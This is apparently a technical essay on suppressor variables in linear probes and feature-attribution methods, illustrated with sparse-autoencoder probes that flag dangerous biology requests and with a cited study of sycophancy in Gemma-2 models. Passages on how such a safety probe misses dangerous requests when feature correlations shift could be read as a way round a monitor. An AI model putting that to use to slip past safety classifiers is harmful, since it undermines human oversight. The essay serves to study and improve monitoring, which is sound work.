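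The pattern can be estimated from less data than the weights, because each of its entries is a single covariance, while least-squares weights require the inverse of the whole covariance matrix. For standardised features, the standard error of an entry is about the same as that of a correlation, or 0.07 with 200 texts. That is still too large for screening thousands of latents. If 16,384 latents had no relation to the score, about 800 would have correlations beyond ±0.14 by chance.

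A badly overfitted probe can still produce a sensible-looking pattern. With more features than training texts, unpenalised least squares can usually match every training label exactly. The scores on the training texts then equal the labels, so the pattern computed from them equals the difference of means, even if the probe is no better than guessing on new texts. We should therefore compute the pattern and check the probe's accuracy on texts that we did not use for training. Haufe and colleagues suggest using the accuracy to decide whether to interpret a pattern at all, because noise that remains in the score also shows up in the pattern.

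Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, suggest interpreting only a classifier's accuracy and not its weights. A researcher trains a separate classifier on each small region of the brain and maps how well each one does. A classifier trained on a region with only suppressors would perform at chance. The approach requires sensible groups of features, which are easy to define in a brain but harder to define among SAE latents, where we would have to group them by description or correlation. It also can't identify which features within a group are informative. For example, the hazard and biology latents together explain 0.39 of the variance in danger, but this doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

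### Reading weight and pattern together

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, show that we can learn more from encoding and decoding models together than from either alone. They ask whether a feature is related to the experimental condition by itself, and whether it helps predict the condition when all the other features are available. If it helps only in combination, they say it provides "brain state context", their description of a suppressor. They object to calling such features confounds because the term implies that these features spoil the analysis, when they provide information about how the features are connected.

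The opposite case is a feature that is related to the condition but adds nothing to the other features. If the experimenter assigned the condition (such as which picture a person sees) at random, the condition must influence that feature only indirectly, through other measured features. If the classifier has an L1 penalty, a zero weight is not enough to show that a feature adds nothing. A better test is to shuffle the feature's values across cases and see whether accuracy drops.

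How to interpret the pattern also depends on whether the label was assigned at random. When the experimenter randomly assigns the condition beforehand, every feature related to it is an effect of it. When the label is a later event, such as a person's response, a related feature may be a cause of the response or may only share a cause with it. When a probe's label is the content of a text, that content is fixed before the network processes it, but researchers seldom assign it at random, so the content and a related feature may still share a cause, such as the source of the texts. When a probe predicts whether the network's answer will be correct, the label is a later event, much like a person's response.

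For each feature, we should report the weight, the pattern entry and, if we have labels, the marginal association with the label. The three-latent probe with an L1 penalty of 0.2 shows why all three are useful. The biology latent has a weight of 0, so the probe doesn't read it. Its pattern entry is 0.60 times that of the hazard latent, so scores still rise with biology. But its correlation with danger is 0, so that rise is an error. Someone with all three numbers would expect false alarms on biology coursework and could test for them.

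## Do attribution methods avoid the problem?

An attribution method scores each feature's importance to a classifier or to one of its decisions. People mostly use these methods on networks that are too complex to read directly, but they also apply to linear classifiers, where we can check the results by hand. Most popular methods give a suppressor a nonzero score.

### Five methods applied to one request

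Suppose the two-latent probe for dangerous biology receives a request with a hazard reading of 2 and a biology reading of 1. The score is 0.78 × 2 − 0.47 × 1 = 1.09.

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes with each feature, which for a linear model is the feature's weight. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records the classifier's score for each, and fits a small linear model to those scores in which the closest copies count most. If the classifier is linear, the fitted model's weights are roughly proportional to the classifier's.

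To compute a feature's Shapley value, we reveal the features of a case one at a time, record how much the expected score changes when we reveal that feature, and average the change over all possible orders. The most common version treats the features as independent. For a linear model, it equals the feature's weight times the feature's deviation from its average.

Permutation importance is the increase in error when we shuffle one feature's values across cases. For unpenalised least squares with standardised features, the mean squared error rises by twice the squared weight. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a case that would alter the decision. In a linear model, that change moves each feature in proportion to its weight.

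| Method | Hazard latent | Biology latent |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, and LIME up to a common factor | 0.78 | −0.47 |
| Shapley value, features treated as independent | 1.56 | −0.47 |
| Permutation importance | 1.22 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual change that brings the score to 0 | −1.03 | +0.62 |

Before permutation, the probe's error is 0.61 of the label's variance. Shuffling the biology latent leaves the biology in the hazard reading uncorrected, which adds 0.22, and subtracts another request's biology, which adds another 0.22. The error is then 1.05, which is worse than predicting the average for every request. Dropping the biology latent and refitting the probe would raise the error by only 0.14. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) warns that permutation importance can be high for a feature associated with other features but not with the label.

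The Shapley value is nonzero because it is calculated as if the two readings were independent. Under that assumption, revealing a biology reading of 1 leaves the expected hazard reading at its average, so the expected score falls by 0.47. But in the data, the hazard reading rises with the biology reading and cancels that drop.

Another version of the Shapley value accounts for the relation between the two readings, but it doesn't give the biology reading zero either. If we reveal the biology reading first, the expected score stays at 0. If we reveal the hazard reading first, the expected score is 1.00, and revealing the biology reading then raises it to 1.09. The biology reading's attribution is the average of its two effects, 0 and 0.09, or about 0.05. It is positive despite the negative weight because this request has a biology reading of 1, which is lower than the 1.2 we would expect from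 a hazard reading of 2.

### Formulas and a benchmark

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what a range of explainable AI (XAI) methods give for a two-feature problem. The first feature is the label, −1 or 1, plus noise. The second, the suppressor, is only noise, but it correlates with the noise in the first. All five methods above give the suppressor a nonzero value whenever the two noise terms correlate. In one of the paper's examples, the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8. The suppressor's weight is then −1.01 times the informative feature's weight, and the paper's formulas give permutation importances of 1.91 for the informative feature and 0.51 for the suppressor.

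A few methods give the suppressor zero. One is the pattern from the Haufe transformation. Two others use the average score among cases with a given value of the feature, which for a suppressor is the same at every value. The last is a Shapley value that divides up the explained variance, but it gives zero only because it reuses the full model's weights for every subset of features. Refitting the model for each subset gives the biology latent a Shapley value of 0.07, the average of the 0 it adds by itself and the 0.14 it adds beside the hazard latent.

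The formulas help explain the results of the 2021 benchmark experiment in *Scrutinizing XAI*. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, each with 8 × 8 pixels. The images had the same layout as the simulated grid of 64 sensors, so one corner contained only the distractor. They trained logistic classifiers at several signal strengths and scored each method by how well its importance values separated the pixels with a signal from the rest. The score was an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

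With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right, but the median AUROC of LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, while that of the pattern came close to 1. SHAP, a widely used way of approximating Shapley values, scored in between, even with its option for correlated features switched on. Permutation importance gave more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal. It marks few pixels, which lowers its AUROC, but a second measure that largely ignores omissions produced a similar ranking.

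The benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is associated with the label. The pattern is based on covariance with the score, so it was bound to do well with an accurate classifier. The result is good evidence against using LIME or permutation importance to locate a signal, but it doesn't show that they describe the score incorrectly. Wilming and colleagues also say that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between applications.

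### Why faithfulness tests reward the same behaviour

For real data, nobody knows the correct attribution, so researchers often test faithfulness instead. They remove the features that a method marks as important and check whether accuracy falls.

In the three-latent probe, fixing the biology latent at its average lowers the explained variance from 0.48 to 0.26, while fixing the secrecy latent lowers it only to 0.39. By this test, a method that ranks biology above secrecy does better than the pattern, which ranks biology last. Some tests retrain the classifier after each removal, but the order stays the same, with a loss of 0.14 for biology and 0.09 for secrecy.

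In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues point out that attribution methods and the tests used to assess them have the same limitation. For example, in Wilming and colleagues' formulas, the suppressor's permutation importance is exactly twice its score on a simple faithfulness test that sets its weight to zero, so a good result on that test provides little independent support for permutation importance.

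### What should importance mean?

Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to have what they call the statistical association property, meaning that every feature a method marks as important is associated with the label. A method can have this property and still leave out associated features, and a method that marked no features would also have it. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary but not sufficient.

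Attributions can mislead people who act on them. Suppose an auditor finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model may use sex to predict job performance, or to remove a difference between the sexes from some other feature, which makes its score less dependent on sex. The auditor would want to respond differently in each case, but a nonzero importance value is compatible with both. *Feature salience* (2026) gives a similar example with image classifiers. If a watermark is only a suppressor, a method may still mark it as important, and someone could wrongly conclude that the classifier has learned to recognise a class by its watermark.

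The opposing view is based on prediction. A developer deciding which inputs to keep needs to know about a suppressor, since accuracy drops without it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) cites a definition under which a feature is important if the model does worse without it. It adds that whether correlations between features distort importance depends on the purpose of the measure. The developer is interested in what *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for such measures, calls conditional association, or what a feature adds when the others are already available.

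*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows with two data sets that the purpose matters. In the first, a logistic regression predicts whether people will default on a loan. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version of Shapley values that treats features as independent.

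The second data set contains the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depends on 40 of them. The version that takes correlations into account recovered more of the 40 genes. The classifier had an L1 penalty and used only some genes from each correlated group, and this version also assigned importance to the others.

Chen and colleagues describe the first version as true to the model and the second as true to the data. But neither has the statistical association property, because both give the biology latent a nonzero value. The loan example also measures only predicted risk. As Haufe and colleagues note, changing a suppressor can improve the prediction without affecting the outcome, so an applicant who followed such advice might get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it.

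The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses and say that no single explanation can serve all purposes. The statistical association property is a reasonable requirement for claims about the label, but the wrong one for choosing inputs, where the loss after refitting directly measures how useful those inputs are.

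### Does the model "use" a suppressor?

An example from Haufe and colleagues shows why the word "use" is ambiguous. In it, X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the label and X₂ is the suppressor, so adding the two features recovers Y. They conclude that changing X₂ would not even affect the output. This is true if X₁ changes with X₂ so that the equation still holds for the same Y, but changing X₂ while holding X₁ fixed does change the output.

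Suppose Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so X₁ = −2 and the score is 1. If we overwrite the second input with 5 and leave the first at −2, the score rises to 3. If we instead change whatever produces X₂ so that X₂ becomes 5, X₁ falls to −4 and the score stays at 1.

The statement "the classifier uses X₂" is ambiguous. It is true if it means that the formula contains X₂ and that changing X₂ alone changes the score, but false if it means that the classifier gives cases different scores because they differ in X₂.

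We could run both experiments on the probe for dangerous biology. Raising only the biology latent inside the activation vector lowers the score. Adding ordinary biology to the text may raise both latents, and if they rise together as in the training data, the score stays the same. The isolated edit still shows what would happen if the usual relation between the latents no longer held. For instance, a new kind of request might activate the biology latent without affecting the hazard latent, and its score would be too low.

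### PatternLocal: a pattern for each decision

The Haufe transformation gives one pattern for a whole linear classifier. PatternLocal, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, extends the idea to single decisions of a nonlinear network. It starts with the weights that LIME or a similar method gives for the case. These define a local linear score ỹ. PatternLocal then fits each feature to this score on the training data, giving more influence to examples close to the case:

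aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The covariance and variance include the closeness weights, and λ is a penalty that stabilises the result.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate this with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, and the best classifier recovers this product by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), so x₃ is a suppressor in a nonlinear problem. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, LIME and the gradient gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

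The proof that the value is exactly zero assumes that features have the same covariances near the case as in the whole data set. This assumption can't hold for a very small neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is equally wide in all directions, the features hardly correlate within it, and the formula returns something proportional to the original weights, including the suppressor's. The neighbourhood has to be large enough to preserve the correlations but small enough for a linear approximation to work.

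In the XAI-TRIS image benchmark, a network has to distinguish simple block shapes on a noisy background. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on two nonlinear tasks, except when the shapes could move and rotate on a correlated background. In that case, two edge detectors that don't use the network did about as well or better.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested attribution methods on brain scans with artificial lesions. They measured how far each method's importance would have to move to match the lesions, so lower scores are better. PatternLocal scored 0.166, hardly better than LIME at 0.171 and worse than a gradient-based method at 0.101. When they counted only regions with an importance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best score, 0.102 against 0.158 for the runner-up. Even then, 83% of its importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for the best gradient-based method, whose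 results varied widely between scans.

Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the adjustable methods, including PatternLocal and LIME, on separate validation images with known answers, which real data lacks. PatternLocal also needs training data similar to the example being explained, and inputs that line up from one example to the next, as brain scans do but ordinary photographs often don't. The published version adds a test on brain recordings of imagined movements, where Gjølbye and colleagues report physiologically plausible explanations.

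### Whitening the features first

Since suppression depends on correlations between features, we might try to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* tests five transformations with 16 attribution methods on small XAI-TRIS images. In the two-feature problem, only partial regression gives the suppressor a weight of zero. This method subtracts from each feature the part that the other features predict.

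In the constructed example, partial regression turns the hazard latent into x₁ − 0.6x₂. The probe gives this new feature a weight of 0.78 and the new biology feature a weight of 0. The score stays the same because the subtraction has moved from the weights into the feature. Someone who still described the first feature as "hazard wording" would overlook the subtraction.

For unpenalised least squares, this success carries over to more than two features. The weight on each remainder equals the original feature's covariance with the label divided by the remainder's variance, so a classical suppressor gets a weight of zero however many features there are. The paper claims otherwise, on the grounds that with more than two features each remainder depends on all the other features.

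On the images, however, partial regression was one of the two weakest transformations. Three of the four image tasks were nonlinear, so the least-squares result doesn't apply to them. Neighbouring pixels on a smoothed background are also so similar that little of each remains after subtracting what the others predict. Three transformations based on eigenvectors did best, making explanations nearly as accurate as they were on uncorrelated backgrounds. The benefit varied considerably between attribution methods and types of classifier, so whitening may help but isn't guaranteed to.

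### cc-Shapley and its need for causal knowledge

*cc-Shapley* aims to correct Shapley values that measure how the expected label changes when we learn a feature's value after observing some of the others. The paper's alternative is to imagine setting the other features by intervention instead of observing them.

In the paper's example of breakfast before a diabetes test, if a doctor had set the glucose level by infusion, it would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, and the size of the breakfast would carry no information about the disease. Carbohydrates therefore get a value of zero. Knowing what the patient ate still makes the glucose reading more informative, but the method attributes that improvement to glucose.

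The paper proves that cc-Shapley has the statistical association property, provided that every independence in the data follows from the causal graph, the diagram of which variables influence which. It also compares the approaches on 3,000 randomly generated linear causal models with eight features each. For each model, it calculates one feature's coefficient, first alone and then with a second feature as context. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient a long way, while setting it left the coefficient unchanged.

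In those simulations, an algorithm could infer the causal graph from the data because the relations were linear and the noise was not normally distributed. In general, the graph has to come from expert knowledge, and the method assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the others. The amount of computation is also an obstacle, because each feature needs two fitted models for every subset of the remaining features. There are 128 such subsets with eight features and 2¹⁰²³ with 1,024 SAE latents. The paper doesn't test approximations that would make larger problems feasible.

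### Features that matter only in combination

Comparing each feature with the label separately also satisfies the statistical association property, and it requires no causal graph. The drawback is that some features are informative only together. Suppose two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Either feature alone leaves the label at even odds, but the two together determine it. (*cc-Shapley* gives this example with features coded as 0 and 1, but with that coding each feature does have an association of its own.)

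A linear classifier can't exploit this combination, since its best weights for both features are zero. A nonlinear probe could, and so could a linear probe with the features' product added as a third feature. If a researcher discarded every latent without a marginal association before training the probe, they would lose both features and any classical suppressors.

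## What can negative weights reveal about a probe built on named features?

Negative weights show what a probe compares its positive features with. We can write any score as P − N plus a constant, where P is the weighted sum of the features with positive weights, and N is the sum of the features with negative weights, weighted by their absolute values. A text scores high if P is large compared with N, so someone who reads only the positive weights sees only one side of the comparison.

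When the features are SAE latents with descriptions, we can describe in words what the probe compares. The two-latent probe for dangerous biology has the score 0.78x₁ − 0.47x₂, or 0.78(x₁ − 0.6x₂), where x₁ is the hazard-wording latent and x₂ is the topic latent, so it detects hazard wording beyond what the topic explains. A list of its positive weights would contain only "hazard wording", the same as for a probe that uses the hazard latent alone.

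Those two probes can classify the same request differently. Suppose a request has a hazard reading of 1 and a biology reading of 2. The hazard-only probe gives it a score of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while the two-latent probe gives it 0.78 × 1 − 0.47 × 2 = −0.16. If both probes flag scores above 0, only the hazard-only probe flags this request. With that much biology we would expect a hazard reading of 1.2, so a reading of 1 is slightly low. Adding the biology latent changes the result for this request, even though that latent has no association with danger across requests.

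The sign of each weight depends on how we code the label. If we trained the same probe to detect harmless requests, every weight would change sign, and the biology latent would be the only one with a positive weight. Someone who looked only at the positive weights would then conclude that the probe recognises harmless requests by their biology content, although harmless requests contain no more biology than dangerous ones.

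In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. If normal blood pressure rises with age, age gets a negative weight, and the model detects blood pressure that is high for the patient's age.

The comparison means something different when the second latent is an ordinary negative predictor. The classroom latent, for example, correlates with danger at −0.3 and not at all with hazard wording. A probe on the hazard latent (x₁) and the classroom latent (x₂) has the score 0.5x₁ − 0.3x₂, or 0.5(x₁ − 0.6x₂). This score subtracts evidence of harmlessness from evidence of danger. The ratio of the weights is the same as in the biology probe, so we can't tell from the weights alone which kind of comparison a probe makes.

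### What happens when a correlation changes

The difference matters when the probe meets new data. Suppose the biology probe keeps its weights, but the hazard latent now responds to chemistry and crime fiction as often as to biology, so the two latents no longer correlate. Each latent's variance and its correlation with danger stay the same. The score's covariance with the label is still 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.39, but its variance is

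w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂r₁₂

which rises from 0.39 to 0.83 when r₁₂ falls from 0.6 to 0. The score's correlation with danger therefore falls from 0.63 to 0.43. The hazard latent alone would still reach 0.50, so the suppressor now makes the probe worse.

| Correlation between the latents in new data | Score's correlation with danger | Score's correlation with biology |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
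| 0.6 (as in training) | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 0 | 0.43 | −0.51 |

The suppressor stops being useful when its correlation with its partner falls to 0.3, half the value in training. Subtracting the suppressor adds its own variance, w₂², and removes 2w₁|w₂|r₁₂. These amounts are equal when r₁₂ = |w₂| / (2w₁). For a classical suppressor with one partner, fitted by least squares without a penalty, this threshold is always half the training correlation.

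In the last row, the score is more closely related to the absence of biology than to danger. We can use the negative weight to predict which requests the probe will get wrong. Requests with a biology reading of 2 used to score 0 on average and now score −0.94, so the probe will miss dangerous requests among them. When hazard wording comes from a crime novel, there is little biology to subtract, so the probe may raise a false alarm.

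The classroom probe depends on the association between classroom wording and the label, so a change in how biology and hazard wording are related would not affect it. If the association between classroom wording and the label disappeared, the score's correlation with danger would fall from 0.58 to 0.43, the same value as for the biology probe, because the two probes have the same ratio of weights.

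### Anthropic's latent for academic formatting

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a flaw in their training data by examining a negative weight. Bricken and colleagues had trained probes to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, and they looked up the texts that activated the most important latents. Probes trained on synthetic prompts often had a large negative weight on a latent that responds to instructions about academic publication formatting. This looked suspicious because formatting has little to do with whether a request is harmful.

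Bricken and colleagues then counted how often the latent was active in each data set. In three of the synthetic sets, it was active on 10 to 15% of prompts, and a strong majority of those prompts were harmless. The probe had learned to treat academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. They call this correlation true in the training data but spurious for a classifier that has to work on other data. Such formatting could lower the harm score even in the probe on raw activations.

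This evidence makes the latent an ordinary negative predictor. It is more active on harmless prompts, so we would expect its weight to be negative, whereas a classical suppressor would be equally active on harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose the classes are equally large, the latent is active on 12% of prompts, and 80% of those are harmless. Treated as either on or off, the latent would then have a correlation of −0.22 with harm. The class sizes matter because if 80% of all prompts were harmless, a latent unrelated to the label would also have 80% of its activity on harmless prompts.

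Bricken and colleagues also set the latent to zero and retrained the probe. Performance fell on most of the synthetic sets, but not on the set labelled "human". We can't tell from this drop what type of feature the latent is, because removing a useful suppressor also lowers performance. There may also be some reciprocal suppression, in which the latent provides its own evidence about the label and corrects other latents. To check, we would have to compare the latent's standardised weight with its correlation with the label.

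*Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept although the concept doesn't causally depend on it. The formatting latent meets this definition. People sometimes call a classical suppressor spurious too, but it doesn't meet the definition because it predicts nothing by itself.

Dropping the formatting latent, or adding harmful prompts with the same formatting, removes a shortcut, but dropping the biology latent would cause more false alarms on harmless biology prompts. If the data were balanced so that academic formatting was equally common in both classes, the formatting latent would lose its marginal association with the label. It could still keep a weight as a suppressor if it correlated with informative latents.

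Bricken and colleagues think latents are particularly good for finding spurious correlations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, agree that latents can reveal them but show that an ordinary probe can too. In a data set of ChatGPT and human texts, they found a latent that distinguishes the two with an AUROC of 0.82 and responds mostly to punctuation. The AI texts ended more often in a period, and the human texts more often in a space. They then ran a probe on raw activations over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and its highest scores were also on punctuation. This works for a probe's one dominant feature, but latents let us separate several features and see the sign of each.

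### Choosing features before the fit

Whether a probe can contain a classical suppressor often depends on how researchers select latents before fitting it. An SAE can have a million latents, so they usually keep only some of them. Kantamneni and colleagues average each latent over the training texts of each class and keep the k latents whose two averages differ most. In most of their experiments, k is 16 or 128. Tyagi and Heimersheim adopted this rule with k = 1,024, and Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, also select latents by mean difference.

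A classical suppressor has the same average in both classes, so this rule ranks it last. If we kept two of the three latents in the constructed example, we would drop biology. Hazard and secrecy would have weights of 0.50 and 0.30, the same as their correlations with danger, so the weights would not be misleading. But the explained variance would fall from 0.48 to 0.34, and the score would correlate with biology at 0.51, because the probe would no longer correct the hazard reading for topic.

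Other common rules also judge latents one at a time. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports that researchers usually rank latents by correlations, differences of class means or separate tests. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which describes a safety filter built on SAE latents, checks its ranking against correlation, mutual information and how well each latent classifies by itself. Mutual information also detects nonlinear relations, so ranking by it could keep a latent whose average is the same in both classes but which varies more in one. But a suppressor that is completely independent of the label has zero mutual information with it.

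Statisticians know this problem from data sets with more features than cases. *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2008) proposed ranking features by their absolute correlation with the outcome and discarding the weak ones. It proved that, under certain conditions, the important features almost surely survive given enough data. *Variable screening with multiple studies* (2017) describes an assumption that makes this screening safe, called partial faithfulness, which says that a feature with no marginal correlation with the outcome also has a coefficient of zero. Classical suppressors violate this assumption by definition, since they have no marginal correlation but a nonzero coefficient.

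Fan and Lv also proposed an iterative version that can recover such features. After a first round of selection, it predicts the outcome from the chosen features and screens the remaining features against the residual. In the two-latent example, the first round picks the hazard latent. The part of danger that this latent doesn't explain correlates with biology at −0.35, so the second round can pick the biology latent. Someone who wants the accuracy suppressors provide could apply the same procedure to SAE latents.

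Selecting latents by difference of means reliably excludes only classical suppressors. A biology latent that correlated with danger at 0.1 could be selected and then get a weight of −0.31, which is negative suppression. The rule also depends on units. With classes of equal size, the difference of means is twice the latent's correlation with the label times its standard deviation. A latent with a correlation of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 10 has a difference of 0.4, so it outranks one with a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, whose difference is 0.3. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge this limitation but kept the rule because Kantamneni and colleagues had found that rescaling helps only when k is below 32. That finding concerns accuracy, though, and a large k leaves more room for latents that are practically suppressors.

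Suppressors can easily get into a probe if its features are selected without using the label. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined the latents across tokens, reduced them to active or inactive and fitted a logistic regression without selecting by difference of means. To classify film reviews as positive or negative, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) kept the 512 latents with the highest average activity out of the 32,768 in an SAE for the small model Pythia-70M.

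Enkhbayar then tested the 512 latents with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that correlates with the other latents as the original does but adds no information about the label. Enkhbayar fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the originals and copies together, then selected the latents whose absolute weights exceeded those of their copies by a margin meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries to at most 10%. The procedure selected 129 latents, from which Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 encode sentiment.

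That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. In this framework, a false discovery is a feature that doesn't improve the prediction once we know all the others. A classical suppressor does improve it, so it would count as a true discovery even though it doesn't encode sentiment. The highest-ranked latent is active on 74% of the sentences, and Enkhbayar suggests that it represents a broadly relevant sentiment pattern. It might instead represent something common to film reviews in general. Comparing its average activity on positive and negative reviews would help distinguish between these explanations.

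### A sycophancy probe and its largest weights

*A Few Bad Neurons*, the 2026 study of sycophancy in two Gemma-2 models, uses the weights of a probe on latents to decide which parts of the network to retrain. It interprets the weights by the rule "The larger the absolute value, the stronger the signal." It describes the few units with very large positive or negative weights as strongly correlated with sycophancy, a claim about marginal association that it infers from the weights.

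The researchers chose layers by comparing sycophantic and non-sycophantic activations. To choose latents within those layers, they trained a first probe on all of the latents for one pass through the data and kept those with the largest weights. A suppressor can pass this selection because the first probe may have given it a large weight. The researchers don't report checking whether the latents with the largest weights in the final probe activate differently in the two classes, although they already had the activations needed to do so.

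Such a check is more important because of how the researchers built the data. They took ordinary questions and wrote two versions of each, one of which included a false belief to invite a sycophantic answer. In their printed example, both versions ask about the same group of German painters, so a latent for art history would be about equally active in both classes. If latents for deference to the user also respond somewhat to the topic, the probe could give the art-history latent a large negative weight to correct for that. Pairing keeps the probe from using topics as shortcuts, but it also makes topic latents plausible classical suppressors.

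The study offers two pieces of indirect evidence for its interpretation. First, the weights for one layer hardly changed when the researchers trained probes on different combinations of layers. But a suppressor's weight can be just as stable, as it was in Haufe and colleagues' simulation with 64 sensors. Second, the researchers translated the latent weights into scores for individual neurons and retrained only the roughly 3% with the largest absolute scores. In the smaller model, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language processing and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics.

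When the researchers chose the neurons with a probe on raw activations instead, the three figures were 50%, 54% and 86%. The retraining had much the same effect either way, so it doesn't confirm that the latents with large weights represent sycophancy. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would have helped show how much the choice matters. A latent's effect on the network is also a separate question from its weight. Guo and colleagues found that changes predicted from a probe had the right sign in only 17 to 35% of their tests on single latents.

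The sycophancy probe's accuracy is also unclear. In one place, the study reports 93 to 100% for the probe on latents and 100% for the probe on raw activations. In another, it reports about 80% and 60%, which reverses their ranking.

### How to read a negative weight

A good first step is to read the texts on which the latent is most active, including some from each class, because its description alone is not enough to establish what it detects. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was about names of researchers and scientific authors. They also had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to detecting the phrase "living room". The lowest-ranked latent, described as being about scientific experiments, did best of the eight when they translated the prompts into French.

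A latent may also be specific to one SAE. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starts. They ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the network's predictions. In GPT-2 and four other models, more than 40 of the top 50 latents had no close match in a second SAE, but in two Gemma models most of the top 50 did have one. Repeating the analysis with a second SAE is worthwhile when an interpretation depends on one heavily weighted latent.

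We next compare the latent's average activation in the two classes and look up its combination of association and weight in the table that distinguishes suppressors from ordinary predictors. If the latent is clearly more active in the negative class, as the formatting latent was, it is evidence for that class on its own, and we should ask whether that would hold outside the training data. If the averages are about equal, the latent may be a suppressor.

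Equal averages on the two classes do not prove that a feature is a suppressor. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* analysed a sentiment probe on Gemma-2-2B and tried to predict the probe's score from the model's internal features. The most informative feature was present in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active on positive and negative texts. The researchers think it detects the kind of text rather than the sentiment. It could be a suppressor or a distractor that the probe failed to remove. Its correlation with the score would help distinguish the two, because a classical suppressor in a well-fitted probe barely correlates with the score, while a distractor that remains in the score does correlate with it.

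To find a suppressor's partners, we can split its weight into parts. With standardised features and unpenalised least squares,

wⱼ = rⱼ − Σ wₖrⱼₖ

where rⱼ is the latent's correlation with the label, rⱼₖ is its correlation with another latent k, and the sum runs over all the other latents. The partners are the latents with the largest products wₖrⱼₖ. In the two-latent probe, the hazard latent accounts for the biology latent's whole weight. In the version with four hazard latents, each contributes −0.21 to the total of −0.86, and we have to treat the four as a group. With a light penalty the formula holds only approximately, but it still identifies the main partners.

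The next step is to refit the probe twice, once without the partners and once without the latent itself, to check that the latent behaves like a suppressor. The second refit also shows which latents gain weight. If another biology latent takes on the negative weight and accuracy hardly changes, the probe is still making the same comparison, and we should describe that comparison in terms of the topic instead of one latent.

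The last step is a test on new data, chosen based on what the refits showed. For an ordinary negative predictor, we need texts whose label is the opposite of what the feature predicts. For the formatting latent, these would be harmful prompts with academic formatting. *UNMASK* (2026) uses this idea to screen text classifiers for shortcuts. It takes examples that contain a cue but don't have the label associated with it, and tests whether the classifier predicts that label more often on them than when the cue is absent.

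To test a suppressor, we need texts in which it appears without its partner or its partner appears without it, such as ordinary biology without hazard wording, and hazard wording from outside biology. We then compare the full probe on these texts with one refitted on the original training data without the suppressor. In the constructed example, the simpler probe reaches 0.50 and the full probe 0.43. If the simpler probe does better, the suppressor's correction doesn't carry over to the new texts, and we should leave the suppressor out or retrain the probe on data that include such texts.

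## How do suppressors affect probes trained on raw activations?

In a probe on raw activations, the suppressor is usually a direction in activation space rather than a named feature. Networks seem to represent many concepts as directions: the more of a concept a text contains, the further its activation vector moves along that concept's direction. If the directions of two concepts aren't perpendicular, a probe for one concept can do better by tilting its weight vector away from that concept's direction to cancel out the other.

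Suppose the probe for dangerous biology reads activation vectors with only two coordinates:

x = danger · (1, 0) + biology · (0.6, 0.8) + noise

Danger is 1 for a dangerous request and −1 for a harmless one. The amount of biology has a variance of 1 and no relation to danger, and each coordinate has its own noise with a variance of 0.16. Within each class, the covariance matrix is

Σ = [0.52, 0.48; 0.48, 0.80]

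The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the danger direction, but the inverse-covariance formula gives weights proportional to (1, −0.6), which point 31 degrees away from it. With these weights, one unit of biology raises the score by 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12, compared with 0.6 for weights of (1, 0). If biology and the noise follow normal distributions, using the tilted weights instead of (1, 0) lowers the error rate from 8% to 2%.

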